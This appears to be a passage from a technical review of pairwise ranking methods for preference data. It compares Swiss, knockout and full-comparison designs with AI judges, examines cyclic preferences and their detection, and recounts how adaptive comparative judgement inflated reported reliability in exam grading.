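The Swiss system's advantage mostly disappears when only first place matters. Sziklai and colleagues also measured the average true rank of the winner and found that the Swiss, the knockout and the two linked knockouts performed similarly. With large skill gaps, full comparison was surprisingly weak at choosing a winner, given how many more matches it used. In the four-response example, many of the extra comparisons likewise don't help identify the best response.

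An equal budget of 80 matches also hides the knockout's main advantage, which is that a developer who needs only a winner can skip the 49 matches for lower places. The remaining 31 matches are about as many as a two-round Swiss needs, and that Swiss would leave eight players unbeaten. Alternatively, the developer could use about 80 comparisons on a best-of-three knockout, which needs at most 77.5 on average if matches stop after two wins. If the best response wins each comparison 70% of the time, this raises its chance of winning the bracket from 17% to 30%. The Knockout algorithm discussed earlier also relies on repeating comparisons within each match.

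Earlier research seems to conflict with these results. Appleton's *May the best man win?* (1995) simulated tournaments of 8 and 16 players and counted how often the best one won. Devriesere and colleagues report that seeded double elimination and a double round-robin performed best, and an ordinary knockout worst. The Swiss system did poorly. Ryvkin and Ortmann (2008) also found that a round-robin was better than a knockout at selecting the best player.

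These comparisons did not give every format the same number of matches. With eight players, a double round-robin takes 56 matches and a knockout takes seven, so the result partly reflects the extra data. Appleton also measured the best player's chance of winning, whereas the Swiss system did well at ranking all the players. The number of players also matters. Playing each match three times greatly improved the best player's chances in Appleton's eight-player tournaments, but Sziklai and colleagues found a smaller gain with 32 players.

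Ryvkin and Ortmann report that when a few players can be exceptionally good, the chance of selecting the best one does not always fall as the field grows. A likely reason is that the best player in a larger field is often further ahead of the others. For a developer, generating more responses could therefore make the best one easier to find if quality varies a lot, but harder if the extra responses are near-copies.

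### Training an agent with five tournament designs

Zhang and colleagues ran the most relevant test on language models, and their results appear to reverse those from sport. They trained an AI travel planner by ranking groups of eight outputs, and repeated the training with five ranking designs. For each comparison, an AI judge was given the pair in both orders. Two other AI judges then compared each trained planner's answers to 250 requests with answers from a fixed set of strong models.

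In the anchor design, the judge compares seven of the outputs with the eighth, which the model produces by choosing the most likely next word at every step. The seeded knockout uses those seven comparisons to seed a bracket of seven more matches.

| Design | Comparisons per group of eight | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
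| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Full comparison | 28 | 32.9% |

The planner's win rate was 16.4% before this stage of training, so every design improved it. The seeded knockout nearly matched full comparison with half as many comparisons, while the Swiss system was more than four points behind.

One reason for the difference is the seeding. In the sports simulation, the seeds came from past results and used none of the comparison budget. Here, the knockout spent half of its budget on new comparisons of the outputs being ranked, which should produce much better seeds, while the Swiss tournament started unseeded. Zhang and colleagues tested neither an unseeded single knockout nor a seeded Swiss tournament, so their results can't separate the effect of the bracket from the effect of the seeding.

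The seeded knockout also used two more comparisons than the Swiss system, and full comparison used more than twice as many. The judge scored each output during a comparison, and the seeded knockout used average scores to order outputs eliminated in the same round, while the Swiss system broke ties with the Buchholz score, which uses only wins and losses.

Most importantly, the win rates measure the trained planner's performance, not the accuracy of the rankings. A better ranking should usually help training, but chance during training can also affect the result. In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to choose between programs that reward a game-playing agent, then trained agents with the winning programs. When the judge ranked the same fixed set of candidates, the Swiss system and full comparison produced the same top three, but in full training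 runs the Swiss version led to a better agent. The researchers warn that this does not show that the Swiss ranking was more accurate.

The travel planner results also depend heavily on one of the five tasks, a search for nearby places. On that task, the seeded knockout's win rate was 69.9%, compared with 43.0% for the Swiss system. Average win rates on the other four tasks were 24.6% for the Swiss system, 24.5% for full comparison, 24.4% for the anchor design and 23.2% for the seeded knockout. The search task had only 50 test requests, and the results include no repeated training runs. The results are good evidence that a seeded knockout can be enough for training, but weak evidence that it is better than a Swiss tournament.

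### Tests with a known right answer

Chess problems allow a more direct test because a computer can check the chosen answer. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* compares three designs for choosing among eight answers to each of 300 problems, with an AI judge deciding the matches. One task required an answer that completed a legal move, and the other required a strong move, which a chess engine scored in pawns.

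| Design | Matches | Legal moves, GPT-5.2 | Legal moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Move quality, GPT-5.2 | Move quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single knockout | 7 | 70.0% | 98.7% | 1.982 | 0.166 |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% | 98.0% | 1.940 | 0.173 |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% | 99.0% | 1.905 | 0.194 |

The model named in each column wrote the answers, and a smaller model from the same family judged them. No design was best in all four columns, and the single knockout scored close to the others with about half as many matches. When its bracket was redrawn five times, its score for GPT-5.2's legal moves ranged from 68.7% to 71.3%, so some of the differences in the table could be due to chance in the draw.

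As in the earlier test on MATH problems, many of these problems had several correct answers among the eight, so a bad draw mattered little. The results are therefore more useful to a developer who needs a good response than to one who needs a complete ranking.

### Agreement with a full comparison

Several recent projects test a design that skips some pairs by checking whether it gives the same ranking as a full pairwise comparison. This shows how much information the developer loses by skipping pairs, but not whether either ranking is right, because both may rely on the same mistaken judge.

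*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used AI judges to compare jokes written by nine language models. Full comparison took 36 judgements per prompt, and a Swiss schedule took 12. The paper measures agreement between the two resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when they put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. It reports a tau of 0.889 on a benchmark of 300 news headlines, but the ranks it lists disagree on three of the 36 pairs, which gives 0.833.

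On a second benchmark with 400 prompts, the two rankings also disagreed on three pairs. Cutting the schedule to eight judgements per prompt increased the number of disagreements to five pairs on both benchmarks. The best model and the worst two kept their places throughout, so the errors were all among the models ranked between them.

The second benchmark also shows that judges can agree more closely even as their rankings move further from the full-comparison results. Under full comparison, the rankings from two AI judges had a tau of 0.889 with each other. With only eight judgements per prompt, their rankings matched exactly, but both had dropped the same model to sixth place. Under full comparison, one judge had ranked it third and the other fourth. Ajayi and Mitra attribute the closer agreement to the sparser data, not to better ranking.

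They also ran a simulation in which the true order was known. With nine contestants and the 12-judgement schedule, tau was 0.944, so one pair out of 36 was in the wrong order. This measures accuracy, but only for a simulated judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and made only random errors.

Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHEPASS*, found something similar when an AI judge compared six language models acting as counselors. Each model had 600 comparisons under the Swiss system and 1,000 under full comparison, and the final scores did not differ significantly between the two designs. The Swiss system used only 40% fewer comparisons, though, because every model still met three of its five possible opponents.

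Triantafyllidis and colleagues found that the Swiss system picked the same top three as a full comparison, for $8.48 instead of $15.40. A knockout cost $2.97 but was less consistent. At an earlier stage of training, it chose a different winner from the one the other two designs chose.

Their knockout was a chain in which the current winner faces each new candidate in turn, so the order of entry matters a lot. If the best of ten candidates wins each match 70% of the time, it has a 4% chance of winning the chain if it enters first and 70% if it enters last. With a random order, its average chance is 23%, compared with 30% in an ordinary bracket of ten with byes. Both designs take nine comparisons, so the chain's poor results are only partial evidence against brackets.

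*Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) fixes the knockout's weakness at ranking by running many brackets. It draws a new bracket between the competing language models for each prompt, then fits one Bradley-Terry model to the results from all prompts. This takes n − 1 comparisons per prompt, one fewer than comparing all n models with a fixed reference answer. Son, Oh and colleagues tested the method on 19 models against a ranking based on human votes, and report that it was more reliable than the reference-answer method. They did not set out to test it against full comparison.

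The simulation may be flawed. As printed, its formula multiplies a model's true chance of winning by the judge's accuracy. With two equal models and a 90% accurate judge, the first model would win only 45% of the time, so the result would depend on which model the formula names first. The printed formula may be a simplification, and the problem doesn't affect the separate experiment with real AI judges.

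A more general problem with applying these leaderboard results to preference data is that leaderboards combine judgements from many prompts. Ajayi and Mitra used 12 judgements for each of 300 headlines, which gave 3,600 in total and an average of 100 for each pair of models. A bad draw on one headline can even out over the others. A developer ranking eight responses to a single prompt has no other prompts to offset a bad draw. The small losses from Swiss schedules on leaderboards therefore probably understate the losses on individual prompts.

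All of these tests compared the designs using simulated players or AI judges. Ajayi and Mitra asked three people to judge 90 pairs of jokes, but only to check the AI judge. The people agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.416 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and adding the main AI judge barely changed the score. In a direct test of the designs, human raters would judge the same responses under each design, with the same number of judgements. A separate group of raters could then decide which design's selected responses were better.

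### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Repetition cancels out random errors, but it fails when a judge makes the same mistake each time.

Position bias, a tendency to favor whichever response comes first or second, is a common example. Suppose A should win 40% of comparisons with B, but 20% of the time the judge chooses the first response without properly comparing them. If A always comes first, it wins:

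0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%

A is now the favorite, so repeating the comparison makes the wrong result more likely. A wins a majority of 101 judgements about two-thirds of the time.

Showing the pair equally often in both orders stops the bias from favoring one response. A wins 52% of the time when it comes first and 32% when it comes second, for an average of 42%. But this is closer to even than the true 40%, so the developer needs about 50% more comparisons than with an unbiased judge to be equally confident that B is better.

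AI judges differ in which position they favor. Chen and colleagues found that their judge chose the counseling session presented first 56.8% of the time and the one presented second 37.5%, even though it judged every match in both orders. The judges in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* usually leaned toward the second answer. When they compared GPT-5.2's solutions, they chose the first only 32% to 36% of the time, depending on the task. A developer therefore can't correct for position bias by assuming that the first response has an advantage.

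Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by cutting each counseling session into stages and alternating which session the judge read first. The judge read the first stage from A and then B, and the second stage from B and then A. This brought the split to 47.4% for the first position and 46.0% for the second. This method works for conversations that follow the same stages, but it would be harder to use with two essays that have different structures.

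Other shared errors are harder to balance out. In the *Aspect-wise* experiments, asking the same AI judge five times per match, instead of once, which answer was better raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on the four tasks with right and wrong answers. Replacing the five identical questions with five different ones, on aspects such as logic and factual accuracy, added another 2.0 to 13.3 points. Both versions used five judgements per match, so the further gain came from changing what the judge looked for.

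Showing the judge more evidence can also help more than changing the tournament. In one set of Swiss tournaments, Triantafyllidis and colleagues varied how many recorded games the judge saw for each candidate. The judge's top choice was one of the two successful candidates in 16 of 30 trials with one game per candidate, and in all 12 trials with three.

AI judges may also be least reliable in the close matches that Swiss tournaments and late knockout rounds produce. Chen and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to compare their AI judge with two professional counselors. The judge and the counselors agreed almost perfectly on pairs with one strong and one weak model. For pairs of strong models, kappa was about 0.57 between the judge and each counselor, but 0.85 between the two counselors. The counselors often preferred the same session when the judge preferred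 the other. The comparison covered only 120 judgements in total, but it suggests that a developer using an AI judge should save some human judgements for the final rounds.

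## What happens when preferences run in circles?

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no ranking of the three responses fits all the results. Such a cycle can result from chance errors, one rater weighing several qualities, or consistent raters who disagree with one another. Collecting more judgements removes cycles caused by chance, but not the others.

Cycles often arise by chance when raters judge each pair once. If three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, random errors produce a cycle 13% of the time. If the three are equally good, a cycle occurs 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

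### One rater, several qualities

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a sensible-looking rule that leads a single person into a cycle. A rater applying it to chatbot answers might care most about accuracy but choose the clearer answer when accuracy differs by only one point, since differences that small are hard to judge.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
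| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 5 |

The rater prefers A to B because A is clearer, and B to C because B is clearer. But C is two points more accurate than A, so the rater prefers C to A.

To test whether people choose this way, Tversky offered students five gambles. From one gamble to the next, the prize fell in equal steps from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The students saw each chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to notice. Of 18 Harvard undergraduates, he kept the eight whose early choices hinted at the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their answers.

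In Tversky's first experiment, six of the eight students chose between gambles in cycles, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. One student chose each gamble over the next in the list 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the last over the first 85% of the time. In a second experiment, 15 selected students chose between college applicants. Their majority choices formed cycles in 30.7% of triples, compared with the 19.9% expected if they had ranked the applicants consistently but made some errors.

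Tversky wanted to know whether cycles could be produced reliably, not how common they are, so he picked options and students that made them likely. In a new group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when the chances of winning were further apart.

### Consistent raters who disagree

Groups can have circular preferences even when none of their members do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in 1785, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply it to language models. Imagine three equal groups of raters:

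| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, and the majority preferences form a cycle.

In a knockout between these three, one response gets a bye to the final. If A gets it, B beats C and then loses to A. If B gets it, C beats A and then loses to B. If C gets it, A beats B and then loses to C. The response with the bye always wins, so the schedule decides the outcome.

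Adding judgements to each match strengthens the effect of the schedule. If one randomly chosen rater decides each match, the response with the bye wins 56% of the time, slightly above the 50% it would win among three equal responses. If a large panel decides each match by majority, the response with the bye wins almost every time.

The same thing can happen within one person whose ranking changes. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a professor who always picks the meeting place closest to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings, and her choices over the term form a cycle although her ranking is consistent every day. Tversky's students might likewise have been switching between consistent rankings. If so, their choices should satisfy a limit for every three options:

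P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

Condorcet's example reaches this limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The largest total for the student described above is 1.15, which is only about one standard error over the limit with 20 judgements per pair.

Regenwetter and colleagues also report a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant under a correct test. A 2005 reanalysis with different statistics again supported Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues checked 107 sets of group data from other studies against limits like the one above. Twelve exceeded those limits, but only four significantly, about as many as expected by chance. However, according to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, Butler and Pogrebna concluded from their own experiments that people's cycles reflected real circular preferences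 and not noise.

Individuals probably don't often have circular preferences. Developers may still find cycles in their data, because it usually pools the choices of many raters, and pooled preferences can be circular even when each rater's are consistent, as with Condorcet's three groups.

### What each design reveals

A knockout doesn't reveal cycles, so inferred pairs, like those the T-pro 2.0 team added to its training data, can be wrong even if every match was judged correctly. In Condorcet's example, when A has the bye, B beats C and then A beats B. The developer infers that A is better than C, although two-thirds of raters would prefer C to A.

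A three-round Swiss tournament among eight responses can't reveal a three-way cycle either. Each response plays once per round, so X, Y and Z would need all three rounds to play one another. Suppose X beats Y in the first round and Y beats Z in the second. Y had no wins when it met Z, so Z had none either. Z still has none after losing, while X has at least one, so they don't meet in the third round. If instead Y beats Z in the first round and X beats Y in the second, X has two wins and Z has at most one, so again they don't meet. Longer Swiss tournaments can reveal some three-way cycles.

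Full comparison exposes every cycle in the results, but the developer still needs a rule for choosing a response. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that the meaning of "best" is far from obvious when preferences may be circular. In Condorcet's example, every response beats one opponent and has an average win rate of 50%, so both the Copeland and Borda scores give a three-way tie.

A von Neumann winner is a lottery that picks responses with probabilities set so that it wins at least half of its comparisons against any single response. With three equal groups, it picks each response a third of the time.

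The rules give different answers when the groups are unequal. If they make up 40%, 35% and 25% of raters, A beats B with 65% of the votes, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. In a three-way cycle, the lottery picks each response in proportion to the winning margin between the other two:

P(pick A) = (margin of B over C) / (sum of the three margins)

Measured from 50%, the margins are 15, 25 and 10 points, so the lottery picks A with probability 25/50.

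| Response | Opponents beaten (Copeland) | Average win rate (Borda) | Probability in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 52.5% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 55.0% | 20% |
| C | 1 | 42.5% | 30% |

B has the best Borda score because it beats C heavily, but the lottery picks it least often. The lottery favors A, whose only loss is the narrowest of the three. Whichever single response the developer picks, most raters would prefer one of the others. A developer who must keep one response can reasonably use the Borda score, while the lottery suits a system that can give different answers to different users.

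Liu and colleagues analyze a training method that aims for this lottery, called Nash learning from human feedback. Two language models are trained against each other, each to write responses that raters prefer to the other's. An ordinary reward model can't represent Condorcet's example, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a set of scores can agree with every majority if and only if there are no cycles.

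A cycle doesn't always prevent a clear winner. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes. The lottery then always picks the fourth response. A knockout would also find it, whatever the draw, if enough raters judged each match. The cycle would still affect a ranking or a set of training pairs.

### Counting cycles

Kendall and Babington Smith's method for counting three-way cycles, which they called circular triads, needs only each response's number of wins. In any three responses without a cycle, exactly one beats both of the others. A response with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the cycles:

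cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2

Their coefficient of consistence compares this count with the largest one possible:

coefficient of consistence = 1 − cycles / largest possible number of cycles

For n responses, the largest possible number of three-way cycles is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even, which gives 20 for eight responses. The coefficient is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible.

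Suppose eight responses have 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. A response with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so 15 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 50 of the 56 triples have a clear winner. The other six are cycles. Eight responses can form at most 20 cyclic triples, so the coefficient of consistency is 1 − 6/20 = 0.7.

Those six cycles could all come from one mistake. In a consistent set of results, the responses would have 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. If the rater wrongly chose the worst response over the best, the wins would match those in the example. A mistake between two neighbors in the ranking would create no cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that the number of cycles is a poor measure of how inconsistent someone is.

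The number of cycles also depends on how close the responses are. If raters judge each pair once, random errors alone produce about two cycles on average among eight responses with Bradley-Terry scores one point apart. The average rises to about 12 if the scores are 0.2 apart, and to 14 if every judgment is a coin toss.

### Telling real cycles from noise

Telling circular preferences from random errors requires repeated comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors are equally likely to produce a cycle in either direction. If a randomly chosen rater from Condorcet's three groups judges each pair, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A appears 30% of the time, and the reverse cycle appears 4% of the time.

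Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, expresses this in terms of log odds, the logarithm of one response's chance of winning divided by its opponent's. Bradley-Terry scores can fit the true chances exactly only if the log odds around every loop add up to zero:

log odds(A over B) + log odds(B over C) + log odds(C over A) = 0

In Condorcet's example, the odds are two to one in each comparison, so the sum is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1. A nonzero sum shows that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, but it doesn't always mean the majorities form a cycle.

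With real data, the sum is never exactly zero, so the developer must estimate how far from zero it would be by chance. One method is to fit a Bradley-Terry model, use it to simulate new data with the same number of judgements per pair, and see how often the simulated data are at least as circular as the real data.

A developer who takes the majority of several judgements has to check the size of each majority as well as its direction. With 15 judgements per pair, all three majorities in Condorcet's example are correct 76% of the time. But three equally good responses still form a cycle a quarter of the time, however many judgements are collected, as long as the number is odd.

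The repeats also need to show where a cycle comes from. If each rater judges all three pairs without a cycle but the majority choices form one, the cycle comes from disagreement among raters. A rater who keeps choosing in a cycle may be using a rule like Tversky's or switching between rankings. If each rater judges only one pair, the data can't distinguish these explanations.

### Cycles in human votes

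Xing applied the simulation test to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and pairs of models with few votes left 15,001 votes across 32 models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the log odds unexplained, measured by squared size. Noise alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

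The test therefore rejects the idea that one score per model explains all the votes, but the best scores come very close. They lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison (a fair coin toss contains one bit), and part of that loss is noise. No individual cycle stood out. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, the evidence for cycles was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

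*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also uses Chatbot Arena votes and finds that GPT-4 was the clear winner among the models it selected, beating each of the others more than half the time. However, the votes did not meet stricter conditions, such as a consistent order for all the models.

Both results concern models and combine votes on many prompts. Cycles among responses to individual prompts could cancel out in these totals, so the Arena data can't show how often they occur. A direct test would have many people judge every pair of responses to the same prompt, with repeats.

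### Cycles among AI judges

Some AI judges are much less consistent than others. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare answers from sets of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in strength and on 8% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

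Position bias caused some of the cycles. The order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. For GPT-4-Turbo, showing each pair in both orders led to 17% to 44% fewer inconsistencies than choosing an order at random, but the model still produced some cycles on prompts where the order made no difference. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles.

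The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models over all the prompts, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. The sizes of the wins were still not fully consistent with one another, so a ranking based on comparisons with one fixed model depended on which model that was. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores gave a ranking closer to the human one on Chatbot Arena, and a Swiss-style schedule did almost as well.

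*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that a smaller judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, was inconsistent 10.8% of the time on two public preference datasets, with the order of the answers varied.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeated comparisons to test whether such cycles were just noise. They had seven openly available models compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. The models judged every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. Their choices broke strong stochastic transitivity more than random errors around one ranking could explain, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order fixed.

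For example, one model had to choose which person a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it also chose the old woman over the athlete, with a strong preference. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings, like Regenwetter's professor. If so, asking one AI judge repeatedly could produce Condorcet's cycle without any disagreement between judges.

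Allowing several rankings helped most in predicting choices about moral dilemmas and half-lives. It helped little or not at all with jokes, which are probably the closest of the four topics to judging the quality of a response. Different rankings also don't always represent different values. One model ranked Denver third by population in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion.

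### Do cycles matter in practice?

Many developers treat cycles as a minor defect in the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes them as local clusters of inconsistent labels, which its developers correct or give less weight before training an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. *ELSPR* (2025) filters circular judgements out of the data used to train AI judges. The small misfit in the Arena votes supports this approach, as does the lack of cycles between whole models in Xu and colleagues' results.

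More worryingly, Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, even if every rater is consistent. But the proof assumes that each rater draws a ranking at random, either with all rankings equally likely or with better responses tending to rank higher. In both cases, the underlying win probabilities contain no cycle. Cycles appear because the number of raters is limited, so a large enough panel would make them rare for a fixed set of responses of different quality. Real raters also agree more than random rankings do.

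To test methods for learning circular preferences, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) created cycles by judging each pair of responses on a different quality, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another. Tests on artificial data like this don't show that cycles are common.

Cycles also tend to appear where a wrong choice matters little. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common between models of similar strength, and a developer can pick any of three nearly equal responses with almost no loss in quality. The exception is when raters want different things. In Condorcet's example, each response is one group's favorite and another group's last choice, so the three can have equal average win rates even though each rater sees large differences between them. Filtering out the cycle as noise would then remove some raters' real preferences from the data. On prompts about politics, morals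 or personal taste, a developer should therefore check whether raters fall into groups before deleting circular judgements.

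## Does adaptive pairing distort the measured quality of the data?

Adaptive pairing can make a set of judgements look much more reliable than it is. Exam researchers ran into this problem in the 2010s, after they began using pairwise comparisons to grade students' work.

In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners see two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the choices into scores.

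Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, helped develop an adaptive version and described it in full in 2012. In *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, Kimbell (2021) explains how it worked in a trial with 357 design portfolios from 17 schools. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round and used Swiss pairing in the next three. From then on, it estimated every portfolio's score after each round and looked for pairs about 0.67 points apart on the Bradley-Terry scale. The favorite in such a pair wins about two times in three, and the comparison gives 90% as much information as an even one.

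Pollitt and his colleagues expected adaptive pairing to need far fewer judgements, because adaptive computer tests can use half as many questions as ordinary tests, or fewer. The trial seemed to confirm this. Its 28 raters made 3,416 judgements, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs, yet the reported reliability was 0.95 out of 1. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

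### What the reliability figure measures

Both numbers are values of scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, give a formula that amounts to:

reliability = (variance of estimated scores − average squared error) / variance of estimated scores

The software estimates the errors from the fitted model because nobody can observe them directly. In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67. Squaring these gives about 9 and 0.45, and (9 − 0.45) / 9 = 0.95.

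*Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, gives split-halves reliability as the other common estimate. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used it for best-worst choices. In comparative judgement, researchers usually split the data by rater. Verhavert and colleagues compared the two estimates on 27 datasets and concluded that scale separation reliability is a good measure of split-halves reliability. But the formula for scale separation reliability gives a higher figure whenever the scores spread out, whatever caused the spread.

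### How luck stretches the scale

Suppose 100 equally good responses each take part in 20 comparisons. About two of them will win 15 or more by luck. If a response wins 15 and loses 5 against opponents with scores near 0, its best-fitting score is ln(15/5), or 1.1.

Adaptive pairing matches a response that wins early by luck with opponents that have higher estimated scores, many of which were also lucky. If those opponents have estimated scores of 1, the same 15 wins give a score of 1 + 1.1 = 2.1. When two lucky responses meet, one must win, and the model counts this as a win over a strong opponent. At the bottom of the table, unlucky responses lower one another's scores in the same way.

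The estimated errors stay small because the paired responses appear evenly matched. If we treat the opponents' scores as known, 20 even comparisons give a standard error of 1 / √(20 × 0.25), or about 0.45. Under random pairing, luck alone would also give the scores of these identical responses a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the reliability would correctly come out near 0. If adaptive pairing raises the standard deviation to 1, the reliability becomes (1 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.8, where 0.2 is the squared standard error.

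In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) found in simulations that adaptive pairing could produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data.

An adaptive schedule is more likely than a random one to produce results that stretch the scale. The likelihood formula isn't at fault, since Hamilton and Tawn show that a given set of results leads to the same scores under either schedule. Coin tosses give a simpler example of the same problem. If people toss a fair coin a fixed number of times, the share of heads averages 50%. If they stop at the first head, it averages 69%, because half of them stop after one toss with a share of 100%.

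### A test with 150 essays

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real judging. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello replied that Pollitt's own simulations were circular, because the spread of scores they treated as realistic came from earlier adaptive studies, whose spreads were in dispute. Bramley and Vitello then ran an experiment in which examiners judged 150 essays from an English exam that students take at 16. They first presented it at a conference, in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017). The table gives the final figures, published in 2019.

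| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 18 | 16 |
| Judgements per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 4.65 | 1.77 |
| Reported reliability | 0.97 | 0.72 |

With a standard deviation of 4.65, an essay one standard deviation better than another should win 99% of the time. Combining all the judgements in the project lowered the standard deviation to 1.52, which implies a win rate of 82%. Reported reliability was also lower for the combined data than for the adaptive data alone, even though the combined data had more than twice as many judgements per essay.

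The examiners in the adaptive study also compared nearly every pair among 20 of the essays. Bramley and Vitello used these comparisons to estimate how much the adaptive scale had stretched, and correcting for the stretch lowered the reliability from 0.97 to 0.84.

That is still higher than the 0.72 for random pairs, so adaptive pairing may have helped. But different examiners judged the random pairs, and they made slightly fewer judgements per essay. The scores from random pairs also agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. The experiment is strong evidence that 0.97 was too high, but it doesn't show that the adaptive scores were worse than the random ones.

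### How two platforms responded

Digital Assess, the company that ran Pollitt's method, saw a similar problem when two teams of raters ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. Two mathematics studies that used the same algorithm had a much smaller gap, with reliability of about 0.9 and correlations of 0.86 and 0.87.

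The company's researchers ran simulations and found that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when raters were inconsistent. Kimbell reports that they recommended pairing items 1.5 to 2.5 points apart instead of 0.67. They also advised waiting before trusting the reliability figure, for at least 15 rounds if the gap was 1.5 or 12 rounds if it was 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 and a wait of 15 rounds seemed sensible, but he asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the trouble.

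A rough calculation supports his doubt. In a pool with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considered realistic, random pairs give on average about 50% as much information as perfectly even ones. Pairs 1.5 points apart give 60%, and pairs 2.5 points apart give 28%. The fix therefore removes most or all of the advantage of adaptive pairing in such a pool, although adaptive pairing would still help if the items differed much more in quality.

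No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Its guidance page, *Reliability*, calls scale separation reliability "contentious and arguably opaque" and recommends also reporting the correlation between scores from two independent groups of raters.

RM Education later acquired Digital Assess's algorithm and adopted the recommended changes in its product RM Compare. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* acknowledges that Bramley's criticism was vital to improving the product. However, RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* advises planning for about ten comparisons per item, watching the live reliability figure, and adding rounds only if it hasn't reached the target. Ten is below the minimum of 12 to 15 rounds that Digital Assess's researchers recommended.

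### Better estimates from adaptive data

Hamilton and Tawn argue that researchers should keep adaptive pairing and change how they estimate the scores. They say adaptive pairing still provides more information per judgement, and that reluctance to use it is holding comparative judgement back.

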